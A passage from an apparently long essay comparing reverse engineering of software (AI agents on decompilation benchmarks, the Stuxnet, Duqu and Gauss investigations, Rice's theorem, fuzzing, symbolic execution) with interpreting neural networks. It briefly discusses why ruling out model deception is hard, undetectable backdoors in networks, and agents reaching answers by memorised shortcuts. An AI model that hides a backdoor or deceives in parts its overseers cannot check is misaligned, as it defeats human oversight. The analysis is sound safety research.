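| Firmware (only six versions) | 5.00 (83%) | 4.67 (67%) | 3.17 (33%) | 2.00 (0%) | 0.83 (0%) |
| Network protocols | 4.42 (66%) | 3.00 (38%) | 1.42 (11%) | 0.56 (3%) | 0.48 (0%) |
| File formats | 4.16 (44%) | 1.61 (6%) | 0.81 (0%) | 0.33 (0%) | 0.08 (0%) |
| Games | 3.52 (0%) | 2.28 (0%) | 1.34 (0%) | 0.47 (0%) | 0.20 (0%) |
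| Malware | 2.06 (8%) | 0.31 (0%) | 0.31 (2%) | 0.00 (0%) | 0.00 (0%) |

GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the short crackmes but completed fewer than 1.5 of six tasks on everything except firmware. Success on small programs is therefore weak evidence of success on large ones, and the same may be true of interpretability methods that work on toy networks. But the best model does much better than GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra, which is not in the table, may do better still.

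Vals AI also lists the score and cost of individual runs. The runs are listed without a model name, but their scores match GPT-5.6 Sol's averages. Each run cost between about $7 and $137, and most of the expensive ones were failed attempts on protected programs. Protection roughly halved success rates overall, but in these runs the effect depended on the program. On malware compiled with the same settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an average of 4.0 tasks without protection and 0.5 with it. For games, the averages were 3.8 and 3.1.

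Vals AI does not mention refusals, and they are unlikely to explain GPT-5.6 Sol's low malware score. It did well on most of the unprotected malware, and even the malware runs that scored zero continued for at least 55 steps. Claude Opus 5 was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on every type of program except malware, where the two were equal. Refusals could explain this, but the malware may also have been too difficult for both.

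In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied where AI agents go wrong. They ran nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on 88 security puzzles and recorded which stages of the analysis each run completed. A language model judged the stages that require understanding, and it agreed with a human expert on 53 of 60 decisions. On the harder puzzles, successful and failed runs were equally likely to work out the relevant control flow, but 76% of the successful runs recognised the main algorithm, compared with 46% of the failed ones.

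Larger budgets and instructions to keep trying turned only 10% to 15% of the failures into successes. Failed runs tended to involve rereading the same code, as the novices in *RE-Mind* did, while successful runs went on to include writing a script that would produce the answer. Writing such a script resembles how people make a guess and test it. The study does not show that rereading caused the failures.

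Agents can also find the right answer without understanding the program. On the easier puzzles, successful runs recognised the algorithm 77% of the time, compared with 95% for failed runs, which suggests that many successful runs found a shortcut. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly answered two of the 27 easier puzzles from their descriptions alone, so it had probably memorised those answers. Researchers who use agents to interpret networks will need to check the explanations as well as the answers.

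### Questions about the whole program

Reading selectively works well when one discovery settles the question. An analyst who finds a serious flaw has shown that a product is insecure, however much code remains unread. But many safety claims about networks are claims that something never happens, such as a model deliberately deceiving its users. A single exception would make such a claim false, and the exception could be in a part that nobody has examined.

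Analysts sometimes establish that something cannot happen. Votipka and colleagues observed one participant who wanted to know whether a program could read a piece of memory before writing to it. The function that wrote to the memory had four paths. Two of them wrote to it, and the other two returned an error code that made the program exit, so the answer was no. He could ignore every instruction that did not affect this question, but he had to check all four paths.

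The same approach can work for a large program if the behaviour has to pass through a place the analyst can identify. For example, a program normally has to ask the operating system to open a network connection, so an analyst can look for those requests and work backwards. Yona looks for bottlenecks like this when he knows little else about a binary. The analyst may still miss some requests, because malware can look up the functions it needs while running, which keeps them out of the list analysts usually check.

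All of a network's answers pass through its output layer, but honest and deceptive answers can use the same words. To rule out deception this way, researchers would have to find something inside the network and show that every deceptive answer depends on it.

Experts also use what programmers normally do to decide what to skip. One participant in the study often sees what looks like an infinite loop in his decompiler's output and assumes the decompiler is wrong, because "in programming, no one does anything all that odd". Yona tries to think like the person who wrote the program. Nobody wrote a trained network's weights, so researchers have less reason to assume the parts they haven't read are ordinary. The assumption can also fail for software when someone wants to hide something. An attacker who knows that analysts ignore functions with a hundred callers could put a backdoor in one.

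## How long did the hardest malware investigations take?

The analysts Votipka and colleagues observed had spent between several hours and a few weeks on their programs, but some malware investigations took much longer. The best documented concerns Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Two teams left dated records of their work. Three employees of the security company Symantec wrote its *Stuxnet Dossier*, which they revised four times as they learned more. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, worked with two employees and gives his own account in *Stuxnet und die Folgen* (Langner, 2017).

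### Stuxnet, from discovery to explanation

The March 2010 version of Stuxnet contains 13 embedded components totaling about 690,000 bytes. The largest replaces a Siemens file that Windows computers use to communicate with controllers, the small industrial computers that open valves and set motor speeds. Symantec estimated that five to ten core developers worked on Stuxnet for six months.

| Date | Step | What it depended on |
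|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2010 | VirusBlokAda, a security company in Belarus, reports the worm | A sample, and the Windows flaw it used to spread |
| 13 July 2010 | Symantec starts its analysis | The same sample becoming known |
| 6 August 2010 | Symantec reports that the worm can hide code on controllers | Reading the code |
| 16 September 2010 | Langner names Iran's nuclear programme as the likely target | Laboratory tests, infection statistics and knowledge of Iranian industry |
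| 30 September 2010 | Symantec publishes its dossier, with the target still unknown | Reading the code |
| November 2010 | Symantec identifies the equipment under attack | Tips from an outside expert |
| December 2010 | Langner links a number in the code to Natanz | A published fact about the plant |
| December 2011 | Langner matches the code to the plant's exact layout | A press photograph |
| February 2013 | Symantec explains a second attack | An older version of the worm |

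Early reports described Stuxnet as a tool for industrial espionage. Langner read one on 15 July, thought it made no sense and put the matter aside. He changed his mind when Symantec listed the Siemens functions that the worm intercepts. Many of them are not needed to read measurements, but engineers' software uses them to load new code onto controllers. Someone without experience of Siemens equipment might have learned little from the list.

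Langner's team began running the worm in a laboratory on 26 August, with a few controllers as bait. The worm inspected them but left them alone. When the team gave it an erased controller, it tried to read data block 8062, even though an erased controller has no data blocks. Langner concluded that the worm was looking for one particular installation that had such a block. The team then faked the conditions it was checking for, and it began loading code. Iran had by far the most infections and few highly automated industries besides its nuclear programme, so Langner suspected that the programme was the target. He published this as a hypothesis three weeks after the tests began.

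The controller code was encrypted, but the worm had to decrypt it before loading it, so the method and the key had to be in the file. Langner's team rewrote the decryption routine, ran the decrypted code through a decompiler for Siemens controllers and turned the output into pseudocode by hand. The last step took hours or days per function.

Symantec had also extracted all the controller code by 30 September, 79 days after it started. But the code only sets numbered addresses to certain values, and whether an address belongs to a pump, a centrifuge or a conveyor belt "cannot be seen from the code", according to Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010), the announcement that accompanied the first edition. The announcement ended with an appeal to anyone who had programmed such controllers in several industries.

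A Dutch expert on Profibus, a standard for industrial networks, replied with tips that led to the findings in Symantec's *Stuxnet Breakthrough*. The worm attacks only if it counts at least 33 devices with either of two identification numbers, which the organisation behind Profibus assigns to manufacturers. One number belongs to a company in Finland and the other, apparently, to a company in Tehran. Both companies make frequency converters, which control the speed of motors.

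Other constants in the code now made sense. The worm waits about 13 days while the motors run between 807 and 1,210 hertz, then raises the frequency to 1,410. About 27 days later it lowers the frequency to 2 hertz and then raises it to 1,064. Few industrial processes use such high speeds, and the United States restricts exports of efficient converters that exceed 600 hertz because they can be used to enrich uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters* added more knowledge from outside the code, judging that the worm could disrupt or destroy centrifuges of the type Iran used.

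### The attack that Symantec had not explained

Symantec prematurely announced in November that it understood the purpose of all of Stuxnet's code. The February 2011 edition of the dossier still describes the purpose of the code for a second type of controller as unknown. That code looked unfinished because one function was missing, along with a data block that specified which devices to control.

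Symantec could nevertheless describe this code in detail. The code is written for six groups of 164 devices. It waits for weeks, records 21 seconds of normal readings, and then interferes with 110 devices in each group for about seven minutes. The dossier lists how many devices the code affects in each of 15 subgroups, but not what happens to them. An account of a neural network circuit could have the same gap.

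Langner came closer shortly before Christmas 2010, when he read that the centrifuges at Natanz stand in groups of 164, known as cascades, a number he already knew from the code. The code also divided each group into 15 stages, which roughly matched a physicist's published estimate of the plant's design. Langner found an exact match a year later, in December 2011, while studying a press photograph of Iran's president in the control room, published in 2008, two years before anyone reported the worm. He realised that the dots on one screen stood for centrifuges. Faint lines divided them into the same 15 stages as in the code.

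The missing function was in an older version, which McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues analysed for Symantec in *Stuxnet 0.5*. The function builds the data block from the labels that the plant's engineers gave their equipment. A label such as PV-A21-8-160 identifies a valve, its module, its cascade and its centrifuge. The labels showed that the code closes valves around the centrifuges, which raises the pressure inside them. So the explanation depended on names written for people to read, the kind of information that stripping removes from an ordinary binary.

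In *More on Stuxnet*, Schneier (2013) calls this valve attack about ten times as complex as the better-known attack on the motors. According to Langner (2013), nobody would have discovered it without the later version. McDonald and colleagues could not tell whether the valve attack had worked, and they say other versions exist that nobody has recovered.

Collecting more copies of the worm also helped. Each copy records the computers it has passed through, but Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available* describes this record as largely useless at first, because the company had too few samples. By February 2011, Symantec had 3,280 samples and could trace 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran.

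Langner says the whole investigation took three years, but he had no funding and did not work on it continuously. Symantec's effort is easier to estimate. If the dossier's three authors worked 40-hour weeks for the first 79 days, they spent about 1,350 hours on the first edition. The true total is higher, because they credit many colleagues with helping.

### Duqu and Gauss

Duqu was a spying program that shared much of its code with Stuxnet. A laboratory in Budapest alerted Symantec to it on 14 October 2011 (Chien, OMurchu and Falliere, *W32.Duqu*). Analysts at the Russian security company Kaspersky knew that one section communicated with the attackers' servers, but they didn't recognise the programming language it was written in. After "countless hours of analysis" they had ruled out the compiler that produced the rest of Duqu, and on 7 March 2012 they published *The Mystery of the Duqu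 Framework*, which asked programmers for help.

Kaspersky's *The mystery of Duqu Framework solved* reports that the appeal drew more than 200 comments and 60 emails. This part of Duqu turned out to be written in C, with custom additions for object-oriented programming, a way of organising code around units that combine data and functions. Kaspersky (2012) announced the result on 20 March, 13 days after the appeal. Readers who had seen similar code identified in days what the analysts had not worked out through further study. The analysts already knew what this part of Duqu did, so not knowing its language limited their understanding of the threat much less than not knowing the purpose of Stuxnet's code had.

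Kaspersky found Gauss, another spying program, in 2012 and could soon describe most of its functions, but not its encrypted payload, the part that carries out the attack. Stuxnet's key was in its own file, whereas Gauss derives its key from the configuration of the computer it is running on. It can decrypt the payload only on a machine with the right configuration, including a particular installed program. Analysts who don't know the target cannot reconstruct the key, as OpenNet Initiative's *Researchers Seek Help Cracking Gauss Mystery Payload* (2012) explains.

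In August 2012, Kaspersky asked cryptographers and mathematicians for help decrypting the payload of the Gauss malware. At the end of the year, a specialist in password recovery released a free program for guessing the key. Kaspersky welcomed it in *Hashcat's GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption cracker* (2012), but the payload was still encrypted. Nobody appears to have published a solution since. More skill at reading code would not help, because the payload's code can't be read without the key.

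### Operation Triangulation and fast16

Operation Triangulation was a spying campaign against iPhones, including those of Kaspersky's staff. Kaspersky announced it in June 2023. In late December, almost seven months later, it presented the full chain of flaws the attackers had used. One step relied on an undocumented feature of Apple's chips, and Kaspersky could not explain how the attackers had learned of it.

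In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne described fast16, sabotage malware with a build date of 30 August 2005. It consists of a service program with three payloads, according to Security Boulevard's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* (2026). One payload alters the results of high-precision calculations in engineering and physics software. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, writes that it is almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and that its operators used it against Iran years before Stuxnet. The gap between the two may be shorter, since Stuxnet's developers registered servers for its earliest known version in November 2005.

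SentinelOne knows how fast16 changes a calculation but has not identified every program it targets, so the exact aim of the sabotage is unclear. The malware searches for particular byte patterns, which the company compared with software of the period. Security Affairs' *Fast16* lists the strongest candidates, which simulate crashes and explosions, the structure of buildings, and the movement of water.

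### Comparing the cases

The times for Stuxnet in the table run from the start of Symantec's analysis.

| Case | Size | People | First useful answer | Purpose | What stayed unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | About 690,000 bytes of components | Three authors and many colleagues at Symantec; three people in Langner's team | 24 days (it puts code on controllers) | 4 months for the motor attack, over 2.5 years for the valve attack | Other versions; whether the valve attack worked |
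| Duqu | One section of a larger file | Kaspersky's analysts and the public | 13 days from the appeal (the language) | Known before the appeal | Whether Stuxnet's authors wrote it or others had their source code |
| Gauss | Several modules | Kaspersky's analysts and outside volunteers | Under three months (it steals data) | Never found for the payload | What the payload does, and to whom |
| Operation Triangulation | A chain of attacks and a spying program | Kaspersky's analysts | By the announcement (it spies on iPhones) | Clear early; the full chain took almost seven months more | How the attackers knew about the chip feature |
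| fast16 | A program with three payloads | SentinelOne's analysts | Unclear | Partly found (it corrupts calculations) | Some of the target programs |

These times leave out the period before anyone noticed the malware, which was often longer. The 2009 version of Stuxnet spread for about a year before VirusBlokAda reported it. Someone submitted the older version to a public malware scanning service in November 2007, more than five years before Symantec published its analysis. A sample of fast16 was on such a service from 2016, according to infosecge's *fast16*. These delays depend on whether anyone has a reason to look at a file, so they don't measure how hard the file is to analyse.

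These cases exaggerate how long ordinary malware takes to analyze, because they became famous for their probable state origin, their unusual difficulty, or both. The list also omits malware that nobody has found, some of which may be even harder to analyze.

### Do these times predict anything about networks?

Size did not determine how long these investigations took. Symantec had all the controller code for the last six weeks of its four months on Stuxnet, but was missing a fact about Profibus. A network with a billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is about 3,000 times the size of Stuxnet's components, so scaling Symantec's four months by size gives roughly a thousand years, which is a meaningless figure.

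The investigations are also a poor guide to how fast similar work would go today, because all except fast16 came to light before capable AI agents existed. Turning decompiled functions into pseudocode took Langner's team hours or days each time. A language model can now attempt this in minutes and might also identify a Profibus number, though neither ability would have helped with Gauss.

Stuxnet shows that reading a mechanism and learning its purpose are separate tasks, and that the second can take much longer. Interpretability researchers have some advantages over Langner, who had no centrifuges. They can run a network on any input, and its developers have the training data. But the decisive clues to Stuxnet existed because people had designed the plant, numbered its devices and labelled its valves. A feature that a network developed in training may correspond to nothing that anyone has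 named, and then there would be no expert to ask.

Symantec's premature announcement matters more for safety than any of the durations. Skilled analysts believed they had explained a whole program when they had not explained its more complex attack. They could discover the mistake because the unexplained code was a separate block. In a neural network, the unexplained part may be spread over many small weights, like those Olah and colleagues left out of their curve circuit, so a similar mistake would be harder to notice.

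## What can be proved about programs and networks in general?

Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no tool can answer every question about every program's behaviour. Such a tool would prevent mistakes like Symantec's with Stuxnet. His theorem does not apply to a single run of a neural network, and the main obstacle to analysing networks is how long it can take.

### Rice's theorem

The theorem concerns a program's input-output behaviour, meaning what it outputs for each input and whether it ever finishes. Sending a file over the internet counts as output, so whether a program ever does this is a property of its behaviour. Whether it contains a multiplication instruction is not, because two programs can behave identically even if only one of them multiplies. A property is trivial if all programs have it or none do.

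Rice's theorem states that for any non-trivial property of input-output behaviour, no algorithm can always determine in finite time whether a program has that property. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) expressed this in terms of the sets of numbers that programs can list.

The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever finishes on a given input. Suppose an algorithm H could always decide this. Someone could then write a program Q that reads the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program finishes when run on its own text. Q then runs forever if H answers yes and stops if H answers no. When Q runs on its own text, H's answer about Q is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

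Now suppose a detector D could tell, for every program, whether it ever sends out a file. To find out whether a program M finishes on an input i, one could write a new program T:

```
run M on input i in a simulator that blocks all file transfers
send out a file
```

T reaches its second line, which sends a file, if and only if M finishes on i. Running D on T would therefore determine whether M finishes on i or runs forever. That would solve the halting problem, so D cannot exist either.

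The same construction works for other properties. Assume a program that runs forever without output lacks the property (if it does have it, use the opposite property). Choose any program B that has the property, and change T's second line to "behave like B". T then has the property exactly when M finishes.

Nothing in this proof depends on compilation. D would fail even if it received the source code with every name and comment, so a perfect decompiler would not get around the theorem.

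A similar argument shows that no disassembler can separate code from data in every program. On a 64-bit Intel-compatible processor, the four bytes that spell "PQRS" are also four valid instructions. A program could print these bytes, run M on i, and then jump to them. The bytes are both text and instructions if M finishes, but only text if it doesn't. A disassembler that labelled them correctly for every M and i would therefore solve the halting problem.

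### What the theorem allows

Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for all programs, but an analyst usually has only one program to analyze. The stock function from earlier, for example, contains no calls and no requests to the operating system, so it doesn't send a file. Lecture notes from the University of Oregon describe the limit as a choice: an analysis can be any two of automatic, certain to finish and exact, but not all three.

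Bounded questions are also answerable. Running a program for a million steps on a given input shows whether it sends a file in that time. A search can also cover all inputs by running the program on the first input for one step, then on the first two for two steps each, and so on. This search will eventually detect a file being sent if the program ever sends one, but otherwise it runs forever without justifying a "no". No general method can always confirm that a program will never do something, which is what many safety claims require.

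The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A program with 1,024 bytes of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible memory states, and after that many steps it must have finished or started repeating itself. Its behaviour is therefore decidable in principle, but the computation would take far too long to be practical.

Most practical tools are automatic and always finish, so they have to give up exactness. Møller and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Static Program Analysis*, conclude that automated reasoning about software generally has to approximate. Georgia Tech's *Static Program Analysis* explains how tools can approximate safely by making only one of their two answers definite. If such a tool reports that a program never sends a file, that is certain, but a report that the program might send one could be a false alarm.

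Abstract interpretation is a standard way to build such a tool. It replaces each value with a description of a set of values, such as a range, and runs the program on the descriptions. Each operation must produce a range that includes every result the real operation could give. If x is between 0 and 3, for example, x + 1 is between 1 and 4. In the following code, adapted from an example by Georgia Tech, x can be any whole number from 0 to 255:

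```c
int y = -x;
int z = x + y;
if (z != 0) send_file();
```

| Line | What can really happen | What the analysis concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | y is between −255 and 0 | y is between −255 and 0 |
| 2 | z is always 0 | z is between −255 and 255 |
| 3 | The program never sends a file | The program might send a file |

The analysis raises a false alarm because it records only the two ranges, not the fact that y is always the negative of x. But it is still sound, because its ranges include every value that can occur. If the condition on the last line were z > 1000, the analysis would prove that the program never sends a file, without trying any of the 256 inputs.

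A more elaborate analysis could avoid this false alarm by recording that x + y = 0, though it would take more computation. But by Rice's theorem, no sound analysis that always finishes can avoid false alarms on every program.

### Does the theorem apply to networks?

A forward pass, which is a single run of a network from input to output, performs a fixed number of arithmetic operations and then stops. It can't simulate a program that might run forever, so the proof of Rice's theorem, which relies on such a simulation, doesn't apply to it. A computer also stores each input in a limited number of bits, so the number of possible inputs is finite. In principle, one could decide any precisely defined property of a forward pass by trying every input.

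In practice, trying every input is hopeless even when the inputs are short. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible inputs of ten tokens. A computer that tried a billion billion of them per second would need about 3 × 10²¹ years. Programs without loops are exempt from Rice's theorem for the same reason and can be just as impractical to check, so weights and code do not differ in this respect.

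A language model generates text by running repeatedly, with each new token added to its input. If the text has a fixed maximum length and the model has no other memory, the number of possible states is still finite. That number becomes unbounded if the surrounding software gives the model unlimited storage.

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer, has unlimited storage and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies what to write, where to move and which state to enter next, given the current state and the symbol in the current storage cell. Some Turing machines that can run any program need only about two dozen rules. A neural network can represent a table that small, and ordinary software can give the network the current state and symbol, then carry out the rule that the network outputs.

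This system can simulate any program if its storage never runs out, the network applies every rule correctly, and the software keeps the loop going. Rice's theorem then applies, even though the weights never change, because the storage holds the program. No algorithm could decide, for all possible initial storage contents, whether the system will ever send out a file.

AI agents that save notes to a disk and reread them resemble this system, although their disks are finite. An agent's behaviour may depend partly on its notes, so even a complete understanding of its weights would not be enough to predict what it does.

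### Verifying a network

Neural network verification tries to prove that a network's outputs satisfy some condition for all inputs in a given range. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies networks whose neurons compute the ReLU function, max(0, x). Given linear inequalities on such a network's inputs and outputs, the problem is to determine whether any input satisfies the input inequalities and produces an output that satisfies the output inequalities. To verify that the network never produces certain outputs, one describes those outputs with the output inequalities and shows that no such input exists.

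This problem is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class NP. NP consists of the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of them, but most computer scientists believe that none exist.

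The hardness proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle in the NP-complete problem 3-SAT consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not c" is 1 − c, and a network can compute whether a clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃ is true:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

This gives 1 if at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds the results for all n clauses, and the verifier has to determine whether any input makes the total n. A fast verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. The full proof also has to handle inputs between 0 and 1.

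Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the original proof. Katz and colleagues had treated an input as evidence that can be checked quickly, but a real number can have endless digits, and they hadn't shown that a suitable input of reasonable length always exists. The repair relies on each ReLU either passing its value on or outputting zero. Choosing one of these options for every ReLU turns the network into a set of linear equations, and a computer can then quickly check whether a suitable input exists. So the problem is decidable even if inputs can be any real numbers. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of options, and Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP, even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

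Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has 300 ReLUs, each either active or inactive, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by splitting a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. It proved for 42 networks that the network never reports the way as clear in certain situations where another aircraft is straight ahead. These proofs took just under eight hours, with about 1,240 splits per network.

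Other properties took much longer. One took 50 hours for a single network, and another was still unresolved when the time limit ran out. Reluplex also found an input on which a network's advice violated the intended rule, confirming a problem that had shown up in simulations. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that Reluplex's proofs are not strictly guaranteed to be correct, because it used rounded arithmetic.

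Proof time depends on the size of the input range as well as the size of the network. For one input, Reluplex took about four hours to prove that changing each input number by up to 0.1 could not change the advice, but only six seconds for changes of up to 0.01. Verifiers have improved since 2017 and can handle much larger image classifiers, but they usually prove similarly narrow claims about small changes to one image. Nobody appears to have proved a broad safety property of a large language model.

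Besides being slow, verifiers can only check conditions that someone has written as a formula. Engineers can express "another aircraft is straight ahead" as inequalities on a few input numbers, but nobody has a comparable formula for "the model is deceiving its user", so even a very fast verifier could not check for deception.

### Finding circuits

Interpretability researchers often want to find a small circuit that is responsible for a behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, define two versions of this problem for simple layered networks of ReLUs:

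- **Local:** given a network, one input and a number u, is there a circuit of at most u neurons that produces the same output as the whole network on that input?
- **Global:** given a network and a number u, is there a circuit of at most u neurons that produces the same output as the whole network on every possible input?

Both are NP-hard. Even an analyst who has the weights and can run any experiment faces an enormous number of candidate circuits. A network of 1,000 neurons, for example, has about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten.

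One of the proofs uses the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a group of people includes k who all know each other. In outline, the network has a neuron for each person and one for each pair who know each other, plus an input neuron and an output neuron. A pair's neuron becomes active only if both people's neurons are active, and the output requires k(k − 1)/2 active pairs. A set of k people can supply that many pairs only if they all know each other. For k = 4, the network has a working circuit of 12 neurons (six pairs, four people, the input and the output) exactly when the group includes four people who all know each other.

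Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham analysed many more versions in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). One involves activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run to test the effect on the output. The middle column of the table covers one input or a fixed list of inputs.

| What the researcher wants to find | For known inputs | For every possible input |
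|---|---|---|
| A circuit of at most u neurons that reproduces the output | NP-complete | Probably harder than NP-complete |
| At most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most k neurons whose patched activations bring about a chosen output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A circuit of any size that reproduces the output, with one neuron it can't do without | Fast | Open |
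| Neurons that respond to all inputs on one list and none on another | Fast | Open |

The global version of the first problem is harder because even checking a proposed circuit is difficult. Researchers can check a circuit on one input by running it once and comparing its output with the network's, but to check it on all inputs they must prove that no input makes the outputs differ, which is itself a verification problem. A circuit that matches the network on a few thousand test examples may therefore still fail on other inputs.

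Unless widely held assumptions are false, no fast algorithm can guarantee finding a circuit even within some fixed number of neurons of the smallest. The problem remains hard for networks with fewer layers.

The problem in the fourth row of the table is easy because a researcher can delete neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before that point still works and needs the last neuron deleted, but some of its other neurons may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a well-known automated method works much like this, removing one component at a time if the effect is small. They argue that this explains why the circuits it finds can be useful but often contain unnecessary parts. Even the smallest circuit may not be the only explanation, since different circuits can produce the same behaviour.

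These results concern circuits that are made of neurons and match the network's output exactly. Researchers often look for circuits made of features and accept outputs that are close to the network's. It is still an open question whether allowing small differences in the output makes the search easier. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

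### What worst-case hardness leaves open

If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, NP-hardness means that every algorithm for the problem is slow or incorrect on some inputs. It does not show that trained networks are among those inputs. The networks in these proofs were constructed to encode logic puzzles or groups of acquaintances, not trained for a practical task. On the drone networks, Reluplex needed about a thousand splits, while the worst case would be astronomically many.

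Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Existing methods often disagree or find circuits that don't reproduce the network's behaviour on new inputs. This is only moderate evidence, because a better method might succeed.

Developers can also try to avoid hard cases. Programmers can use languages whose rules prevent certain errors, and AI developers could choose networks that are easier to verify. Sälzer and Lange show that verification is fast if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, but networks that small can't do what language models do.

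An attacker can deliberately make a program hard to analyze, as the still-encrypted payload of the Gauss malware shows. Theorists have shown that no method can perfectly obfuscate every program, but an attacker needs to hide only one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can also put a backdoor that no efficient test can detect into some kinds of network.

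## What does running a program reveal that reading it does not?

Reading the stock function's machine code left some questions open, such as what the first four bytes of each record hold. An analyst can often settle them by running the program in a debugger. For example, the analyst can pause the program at the stock function and look at the memory that rdi points to. If successive records start with 1001, 1002 and 1003, those bytes are probably an id. The analyst can also change the memory, for instance by setting one record's marker to 1, and check that the total falls.

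A tracer records a run without stopping it, for instance by listing every function call. Running a program also shows where its computed jumps lead and exposes code that it decrypts only in memory. But some programs check for a debugger and behave differently if they find one.

Each run covers only one input, so the analyst has to choose inputs that reach the interesting code. This function shows how hard that can be:

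```c
void check(unsigned int x) {
    if ((x ^ 0x5A5A) == 0x1234)
        unlock();
}
```

The prefix 0x marks numbers written in base 16. The XOR operation, written ^, compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Only one of the 2³² possible values of x unlocks anything. Random guessing would take about 4.3 billion tries on average, or about 50 days at a thousand tries per second.

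### Fuzzing

Coverage-guided fuzzing improves on random guessing by keeping track of which code each input reaches. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) made the technique popular. AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach*, from the project that continues AFL, outlines its loop:

1. Put some sample inputs in a queue.
2. Take the next input and shorten it as far as possible without changing how the program handles it.
3. Make many altered copies, for example by flipping bits, adding small numbers or joining two inputs together.
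4. Run the program on each copy and record which code it reaches.
5. Add a copy to the queue if it reached something new, and otherwise discard it.
6. Return to step 2.

AFL saves any input that crashes the program, and a person can then investigate the cause.

To record which code a run reaches, AFL adds a few instructions at each branch. These combine the ID numbers of the last two blocks into a position in a table and add one to the count there, so the table counts jumps between blocks, called edges. A run through blocks A, B, C, D and E uses different edges from a run through A, B, D, C and E, although both visit the same blocks. AFL also distinguishes a block that runs twice from one that runs once, but not a loop that repeats 48 times from one that repeats 47 times. If the source code is unavailable, AFL can run the binary in an emulator that does the counting.

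The fuzzer alters inputs blindly, but it reaches much more of the program by keeping the useful alterations. AFL++'s *Technical Details* describes a test on GNU patch, a program that applies lists of changes to files. Starting from a dummy text file, blind fuzzing reached 265 edges. With a similar number of runs, AFL reached 2,597 and produced a list of changes in four parts without being given the file format.

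None of this helps with the function above, because every wrong x takes the same edge. AFL discards them all and is still trying values at random. If the program checked x one byte at a time, with a branch after each byte, AFL could keep an input as soon as its first byte was right. Trying all 256 values of each of the four bytes, in the order the program checks the bytes, would then take at most 1,024 runs. Fuzzing works best on programs that check their input in small steps, as programs that read structured files usually do.

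### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution runs a program on unknowns instead of values. In *KLEE* (2008), Cadar, Dunbar and Engler describe a well-known tool for this. On the function above, KLEE would do the following:

1. It sets x to an unknown X, which can be any 32-bit number.
2. At the XOR, it stores the expression X ^ 0x5A5A instead of a number.
3. At the comparison, it asks a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, whether each outcome is possible. Both are, so KLEE makes two copies of the program's state. One continues with the condition X ^ 0x5A5A = 0x1234, and the other with the condition that the two sides differ.
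4. At the end of each path, it asks the solver for a value of X that satisfies all the conditions collected along the way, known as the path condition. For the path that calls `unlock`, the solver returns 0x486E.

The solver is fast because it can treat each bit of x separately. A bit must be 1 where 0x5A5A and 0x1234 differ and 0 where they match, so the solver needs 32 easy steps instead of 4.3 billion guesses. If x had 64 bits, the solver would need only 64 steps, while random guessing at the same speed would take over 500 million years. But if the program compared a cryptographic hash of x, a scrambled value designed to be impractical to reverse, the solver would probably do no better than guessing.

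KLEE also checks for errors along each path. Before a division, for example, it uses the solver to check whether the divisor could be zero. If the solver rules this out, the result holds for every input that takes that path, whereas an ordinary run tests only one input.

The main problem is the number of paths. A program with 40 independent if-statements in a row has 2⁴⁰ paths, or about 10¹². Following a thousand of them per second would take about 35 years. A fuzzer could take both sides of all 40 branches with two well-chosen inputs, which would cover every edge but only two of the paths. It could easily miss a flaw that requires a particular combination of branches.

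Cadar and colleagues encountered this problem even in small programs. On `hostid`, which prints a computer's identification number, KLEE tracked 95,982 unfinished paths at once. To manage this, KLEE prioritizes which paths to follow and simplifies queries before passing them to the solver, which still accounts for most of the running time.

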